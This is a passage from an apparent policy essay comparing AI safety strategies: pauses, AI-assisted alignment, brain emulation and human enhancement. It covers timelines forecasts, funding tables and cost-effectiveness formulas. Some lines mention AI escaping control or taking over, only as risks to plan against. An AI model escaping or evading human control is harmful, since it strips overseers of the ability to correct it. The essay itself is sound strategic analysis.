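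In Jones's central case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to about 0.67%. That fall of only about 0.03 percentage points a year would justify the spending, but under either view in the break-even table it wouldn't justify waiting. If the risk is that low, the sensible policy is to pay for a lot of safety work without slowing down. However, Jones chose these figures to illustrate the model, and nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety spending would reduce the risk.

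Another problem with the enhanced-human route is that its benefits come at the end. The risk might hardly fall for about 20 years while the children grow up. The delay would look like a failure until shortly before it worked, so governments would be tempted to give up. If the risk is 20% now and there is an even chance that the delay collapses after 12 years without reducing it, the delay would be a bad gamble for people now alive, even if the full 25 years made AI perfectly safe. If all generations count, it would still be worthwhile as long as the full delay cut the risk to about 17% or less.

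### Could waiting add to the danger?

Some people think a delay would make the eventual AI more dangerous. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which computers keep getting cheaper while AI development stands still. Many more groups, including small ones with no safety team, could then afford to build a superintelligence.

Bostrom also lists many political dangers of pausing. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Tight enforcement could require a powerful surveillance system that outlasts the reason for it. He is less worried about a leading company using up its lead to pause, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up.

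A modest chance that a delay ends in a worse race can cancel its benefit. Suppose a two-year delay would reduce the risk from 20% to 16% if it went well, but raise it to 30% if it ended in a worse race. If only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile only when the chance of a worse race is below about 20%. If all generations count, that chance can be as high as 27%.

A delay might also never end. If a two-year pause had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent ban, it would have to reduce risk by much more to be justified. Again starting from a risk of 20%, the required reduction would rise from 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points for people now alive, and from 0.1 to 4.4 for all generations. The possibility of a permanent ban should therefore worry people who care about the distant future at least as much as those who want to live longer. But for people who care about the distant future, a ban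 would have to last a very long time to count as permanent, and Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases.

The order in which technologies arrive matters too. The estimate of 0.09% a year assumes that other dangers are spread evenly over the century, but much of the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 30, might come within a few years of a breakthrough in biology. If a two-year delay moved superintelligence from just before that breakthrough to just after it, the delay could add about 3 percentage points of risk instead of 0.2. McAleese proposes slowing the other dangerous technologies as well, which would preserve the extra time for alignment but require even more cooperation.

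Safety progress can lead developers to launch sooner. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even larger ones. A safety technique that makes a reckless launch slightly less dangerous could lead a selfish developer to go ahead. The total risk might then rise, even though the technique works.

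## Which route suits a given amount of time and money?

The earlier examples assumed that, without restraint, developers would leave the safety range in 8 years. Some forecasters now expect very advanced AI much sooner, while others expect it to take decades.

### How long might there be?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has one of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather have this AI alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much.

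The group expected a later date until recently. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, at which a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated the same milestone from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is $u$ today and $U$ when the automated coder arrives, and $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

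$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 at the end of the wait, and a doubling time of 5 months. These imply a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date moves to November 2027. If uplift was only 1.04 in August, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered plausible, the date moves to 2030.

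METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the group's minds. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress there 1.7 times as fast, which had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even their most aggressive model. Their estimates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher now range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The dates also depend heavily on a short burst of progress at one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

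Other people who took METR's findings seriously changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that these forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI Futures Project's original scenario predicted. These data are good evidence against projecting benchmark results onto real research, but weaker evidence against METR's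 finding, because AI could speed up a company by doing many short tasks, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

Much longer forecasts come from surveys. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would outperform the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human workers. The median answer was 2050. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can score the prediction properly.

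Forecasts for advanced AI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to adopt the machines. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions on general AI, and the harder one includes a test of robotics.

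| Source | What has to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
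| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than most top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |

Hassabis's estimate comes from the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. As recently as December 2025, he had said AGI could be five to ten years away.

The track record so far favours the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Progress that the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years were off by the same factor, AGI would arrive in two to nine years.

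A two-year window is therefore likely enough that a sensible plan has to cover it. A ten-year window is possible without restraint, but a thirty-year window would probably require a lot of restraint. If developers would leave the safety range in two years instead of eight, the optimistic schedule for emulation would need 20 years of restraint, and the fast schedule for enhancement would need 31 years.

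### What could finish?

The table below shows which routes fit each of three time windows and three budgets. "Government scale" means hundreds of billions of dollars and the power to pass laws. The table lists a route as possible if neither time nor money rules it out, but the route could still fail for other reasons.

| Time | $100 million | $10 billion | Government scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | AI-assisted, as help for a company that already has strong models. The others lack time. | AI-assisted, if people can check enough of the work. The others lack time. | AI-assisted. A government could also order a halt and so gain more years. |
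| 10 years | AI-assisted, or humans-only if a small team finds a shortcut. Emulation might reach a fly. Enhancement lacks the money to develop its technique. | AI-assisted or humans-only. Emulation might reach a mouse. The first enhanced children would be about two years old. | AI-assisted or humans-only. Enhancing adults is a long shot. Human emulation would need AI to do much of the neuroscience. |
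| 30 years | AI-assisted, or humans-only with a tiny staff. Emulation and enhancement lack money. | AI-assisted or humans-only. Enhanced people would have two years to work at best. Human emulation would need much cheaper scanning. | All four, if the halt lasts and the optimistic schedules are right. |

The group with two years and $10 billion could spend a tenth of its money on AI researchers. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues paid, that would buy about 45 million hours of work, the same as 11,000 people working 40-hour weeks for two years. If every 100 hours produced one result, and an expert needed ten hours to check it (both figures are invented), checking everything would occupy about 1,100 experts full-time for two years.

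The group could afford them, since they would cost $1.1 billion at $500,000 a year each. But it probably couldn't find enough people with the necessary judgement, and training more would take years. It would have to check a sample and rely on AI for the rest, which risks the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues describe. It would also need access to a leading company's models. The remaining $8 billion could pay for computing power, security and ways to verify a halt, but it couldn't make any other route achievable within two years.

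A government with thirty years could follow every route at once. If the fast schedule for enhancement held, the first children would be born in year 8 and finish training in year 28. That would leave them two years to solve alignment instead of the five the schedule allows. On the cautious schedule, the technique would not be approved until year 30.

Emulation would fit the available time better if it arrived by Schons's optimistic date, about 22 years from now. That would leave eight years to use the emulated people, and 100 of them running at twice normal speed would do 1,600 years of work in that time. But Schons also allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years, so emulation could easily arrive too late.

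Only ordinary researchers and their AI tools could work for the whole thirty years. For $2 billion a year, a government could employ 5,000 researchers at $400,000 each, which would be a fair test of Soares's view of the problem. A total of $100 million spread over the same thirty years would pay for only about $3.3 million of research a year, less than twice MIRI's budget in 2017.

All of this depends on the halt lasting. For a thirty-year halt to have an even chance of lasting, its chance of collapsing each year could be no more than 2.3%. For a ten-year halt, the limit would be 6.7%. The last decade of a thirty-year halt would probably be the hardest to enforce, because algorithms would have improved.

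### What can more money speed up?

Money helps most when many people or machines can do the same job at once. The cheaper plan for scanning a human brain in a year needs about 16,000 microscopes. Manufacturers worldwide make only a few hundred comparable ones a year, so a project would have to build factories first, which is expensive but ordinary manufacturing work.

More money can only partly speed up experiments on laboratory-grown neurons. According to the 2026 memo on emulation, a project could make a million measurements in a year with about 60 microscopes and five automated systems for growing cells. With 6,000 microscopes and 500 systems, it could make a hundred million. But if researchers had to wait for one batch of neurons to mature before designing the next, they could complete only four to twelve rounds a year, whatever their budget.

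Each round of research takes longer with adult enhancement. Benson-Tilsen thinks each tenfold increase in the number of connections in a brain implant could take several years of research. Volunteers might then need months or years to develop new ways of thinking before anyone could tell whether the implant worked. A well-funded project could test ten designs at once, which would help a lot if nobody knew which was best, but it couldn't make a two-year trial finish sooner.

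Childhood is the extreme case, so money does the most for germline enhancement before the first birth.

The humans-only and AI-assisted routes have fewer fixed delays, but both will eventually require work that has to be done in order, such as watching how a model behaves after months of use.

### What is money for emulation worth?

The 2026 memo estimates how much an early donation to emulation would reduce the risk from AI. It considers a favourable case, in which governments recognise the danger soon after AGI arrives and impose a moratorium on further development. Existing AI then helps to produce emulated people in about a year. A donation made now matters only if it speeds up this work enough for emulated people to arrive before the moratorium collapses.

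Suppose that emulation takes $T$ months with the donation and $T+D$ months without it. If the moratorium has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, the chance that it lasts $T$ months is about $e^{-hT}$, and the chance that it then collapses within the next $D$ months is about $hD$. The donation therefore raises the chance of success by about

$$hD\,e^{-hT}.$$

A very stable moratorium would last long enough without the donation, and a very unstable one would collapse too soon even with it. The gain is largest when $h=1/T$, so it can't exceed

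$$\frac{D}{eT}.$$

The memo takes $T$ as 12 months and assumes that a $100 million donation would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. The donation could then add at most $0.3/(2.718\times12)$, or 0.9%. The collapse rate is unlikely to be exactly the rate that makes the donation most useful, so the memo lowers this to 0.3%.

The nine days come from a pessimistic view of early research. If AGI is ten years away, all the work on emulation before then would save only two months, because AI would later redo most of it faster and better. A $100 million donor would provide about 15% of that decade's funding, so their share of the time saved would be 0.3 months, or about nine days. If AGI were three years away, the donor would provide half of a much smaller amount of total funding and save about as much time.

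The next step is the chance that any of this matters. The memo gives 1% for a world where copies of trusted people are useful and governments agree to a moratorium. Since it puts their usefulness at 10%, it implies about 10% for the moratorium. If both hold, having emulated people before the collapse would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The total is

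$$0.003\times0.01\times1{,}000=0.03\text{ basis points}$$

for $100 million, or 0.3 per billion dollars.

Most of these inputs are guesses, so the following table changes them one at a time and then three together.

| Assumption | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| The memo's estimate | 0.3 |
| Ideal collapse rate, so the gain is 0.9% | 0.9 |
| $100 million saves three months | 3 |
| 50% chance of a moratorium | 1.5 |
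| 50% chance that emulated people are useful | 1.5 |
| Three months saved and both chances at 50% | 75 |
| Emulated people reduce the risk by only 1 point | 0.03 |

Someone with moderately different opinions could therefore reach an answer 250 times as high. The answer also depends on the size of the donation, because ten times as much money saves only about twice as much time. The memo's figures imply 1.5 basis points per billion dollars for the first $10 million, but only 0.05 for a $1 billion donation.

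Even by the memo's estimate, emulation isn't obviously a bad investment in absolute terms. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by 0.03 basis points, or three in a million, would save about 25,000 lives on average. That is roughly $4,000 per life, far less than the $10 million at which Jones values one. Emulation looks like a poor investment only if other work on AI safety is much more effective. Many people who work on AI safety believe it is, but nobody has measured this.

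A more serious problem is that the donation could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. If it left one day less for alignment work, as the memo's estimate implies, and a year of that work lowers the risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed, the donation would add about 0.27 basis points of risk, nine times the benefit. If a year of work lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the harm and the benefit would roughly cancel. Both estimates are crude, but they suggest that a donor should care more about which emulation research to fund than about how many days it would save.

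The formula also works for slower science, because only the ratio of $D$ to $T$ matters. Developing emulation without advanced AI might take 22 years. A donation that saved one of those years would add at most 1.7% to the chance of success. But a moratorium with a reasonable chance of lasting 22 years would be much harder to get than one that had to last 12 months.

### How much restraint would governments and companies allow?

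In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, described four plans for different amounts of political will. Plan A requires a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and lets developers slow down for perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the US government treats extending American companies' lead as a top national security priority, which leaves one to three years for safety work.

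Plan C relies on the leading company, which has a lead of two to nine months and is willing to spend much of it on safety. In Plan D, the company doesn't take the danger very seriously in practice, so the safety work falls to about 10 to 30 employees who do, with perhaps 3% of the company's computing power.

Even the ten years in Plan A wouldn't be enough for enhanced children to grow up, or for people to emulate a human brain without advanced AI. All four plans therefore fit the AI-assisted route best, but they allow very different versions of it. With ten years, people could examine each generation of AI before it helped build the next, while a few months would let them repair known faults and monitor their systems closely. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 is most like a small part of Plan C.

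Greenblatt also worked on a more detailed Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The group recommends this scenario but doesn't predict it. In it, the US and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence but thinks they can slow it down enough to prepare.

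Plan A depends on cooperation between the US and China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US government eventually realises it can't control AI while the race continues, and the two countries create a joint system of regulation. AI development slows but doesn't stop completely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that GDP might still double every year during the slowdown.

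The November forecasts make this plan more urgent and more difficult. If a superhuman researcher would otherwise arrive in 2027, negotiators can't wait until the end of the decade, and delaying superintelligence until 2040 would take longer than the scenario's ten years. Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement.

A stricter agreement might gain more time. One participant in a discussion of the plan estimated that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could often gain 15 to 30 years by themselves. Another asked why a related plan for a longer stop left out human enhancement. Enhancement would be a natural addition, since a halt of 30 years is about the shortest that would let enhanced children contribute.

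### Why fund enhancement now?

Benson-Tilsen wants more money for enhancement, even though AGI may come too soon for it to help, partly because so few people work on enhancement. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up enhancement. He also argues that if AGI is five years away and alignment is very hard, there may be little that any donor can do. The case for funding enhancement then depends on how much it would help if AGI takes longer.

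His best argument is that if people need enhanced researchers to end the danger, getting those researchers a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer.

Current funding is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment. At $4 million a year, it would take 50 years to pay for a germline technique, even at the lowest earlier estimate of $200 million. Benson-Tilsen, one of the fund's advisers for the 2026 round, is interested in adult methods, ethics and policy as well as embryos, but would need to be convinced that emulation is safe before recommending money for it. Companies that sell embryo tests or grow eggs will pay for some of the work, though mostly where they expect customers.

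The benefit is easy to exaggerate. If there were a 10% chance of a halt that cut the yearly chance of AGI to 2.5%, and enhanced people would then succeed half the time, a $500 million donation that brought their success forward from year 50 to year 40 would reduce the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. That is 80 basis points per billion dollars, more than 200 times the memo's figure for emulation.

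But nearly all of the difference comes from the ten years. Contrary to the memo, this example assumes that AI won't soon make most early research obsolete. If AI later redid most of the biology and the $500 million saved only one month, the gain would fall to about 0.8 basis points per billion. A donor who expects useful AI scientists soon therefore has much less reason to fund either kind of biology now, unless the early work also removes delays that AI can't, such as the wait for public and regulatory approval.

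### Which order would work best?

The routes can be combined, with one leading to another. For example, governments might halt AI development once AI could do excellent biology but before it could escape control. They could then use the existing AI to develop enhancement or emulation, and let the enhanced or emulated people work on alignment.

AI help would favour emulation over enhancement. It could cut the wait for a human emulation from 22 years to perhaps two, allowing for the memo's one-year estimate being somewhat optimistic. Enhancement would still take about 28.5 years on the fast schedule. If the halt had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 5% chance of lasting 28.5.

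The AI might cause a catastrophe while doing the biology. The longer the halt is likely to last without AI help, the less of that risk people should accept. If the halt had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, people would have a 10% chance of reaching emulation after 22 years without AI help. If emulation were their only hope, they should prefer the two-year plan unless using the AI had more than about an 88% chance of ending in disaster. If the yearly chance of collapse were 2%, they would have a 64% chance of lasting 22 years, and the tolerable risk from AI would fall to about 33%.

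Such an AI could do alignment research directly, but people can check more of its results in neuroscience, for example by testing an emulated mouse's memory. The plan's weakness is that governments would have to halt development at just the right level of capability, and they might discover that level only after developers had passed it.

Before the halt, governments need a way to count chips, laboratories need reliable tests of biological results, and an enhancement programme needs a technique that the public will accept. Work on verification should usually come first because it can lengthen the time available for every other route. A germline technique is also worth starting early because no later breakthrough can make up for children being born ten years too late.

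### When is it better to spread the money?

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for plans that still work if some of their assumptions fail. Three separate plans can survive two failures, whereas a single plan that needs three things to go right fails if any of them goes wrong. Mowshowitz makes a related point about timing: a plan is bad if it would take too long should AI arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback should AI take longer.

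Pursuing several routes helps less if they can fail for the same reason. If three routes each have an independent 20% chance of success, at least one will succeed 49% of the time. If all three require a halt that has a 50% chance of happening, and each has an independent 40% chance of success during it, the figure falls to 39%. If the halt has only a 25% chance of happening and each route has an 80% chance of success during it, the figure is 25%.

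Now suppose that putting all the money into one route would raise its chance of success from 20% to 35%. Spreading the money would then be better in the first two cases and worse in the third. Enhancement and emulation both depend on a long halt, so a donor who funds only those two is less diversified than it seems. Also funding the halt itself, or AI-assisted research that might succeed without a long halt, would help protect the donor against the halt ending too soon.

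Spreading a small budget across neglected fields also makes sense, because the first few million dollars in each field usually achieve more than the last. But some projects are useless when half finished, such as scanning a human brain to emulate an alignment researcher. A government should therefore fund many small tests, such as emulating a fly and trying several ways to correct the marks on DNA, and commit to a human-scale project only after one of them works.

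A funder should also decide in advance what evidence would change its plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. A funder that saw either sign could move money from the slowest biology to checking AI research and enforcing a halt. It could move money back if a halt then proved durable.

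An individual donor doesn't have to copy the whole mix, because everyone's combined spending is what matters. Benson-Tilsen points out that people who choose separately may all back the same favourite. An extra $10 million would add little to what the AI companies spend on safety, but could more than double the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round for enhancement. That is a reason to look for neglected work, provided the donor also asks whether it is neglected because it is unlikely to finish in time.
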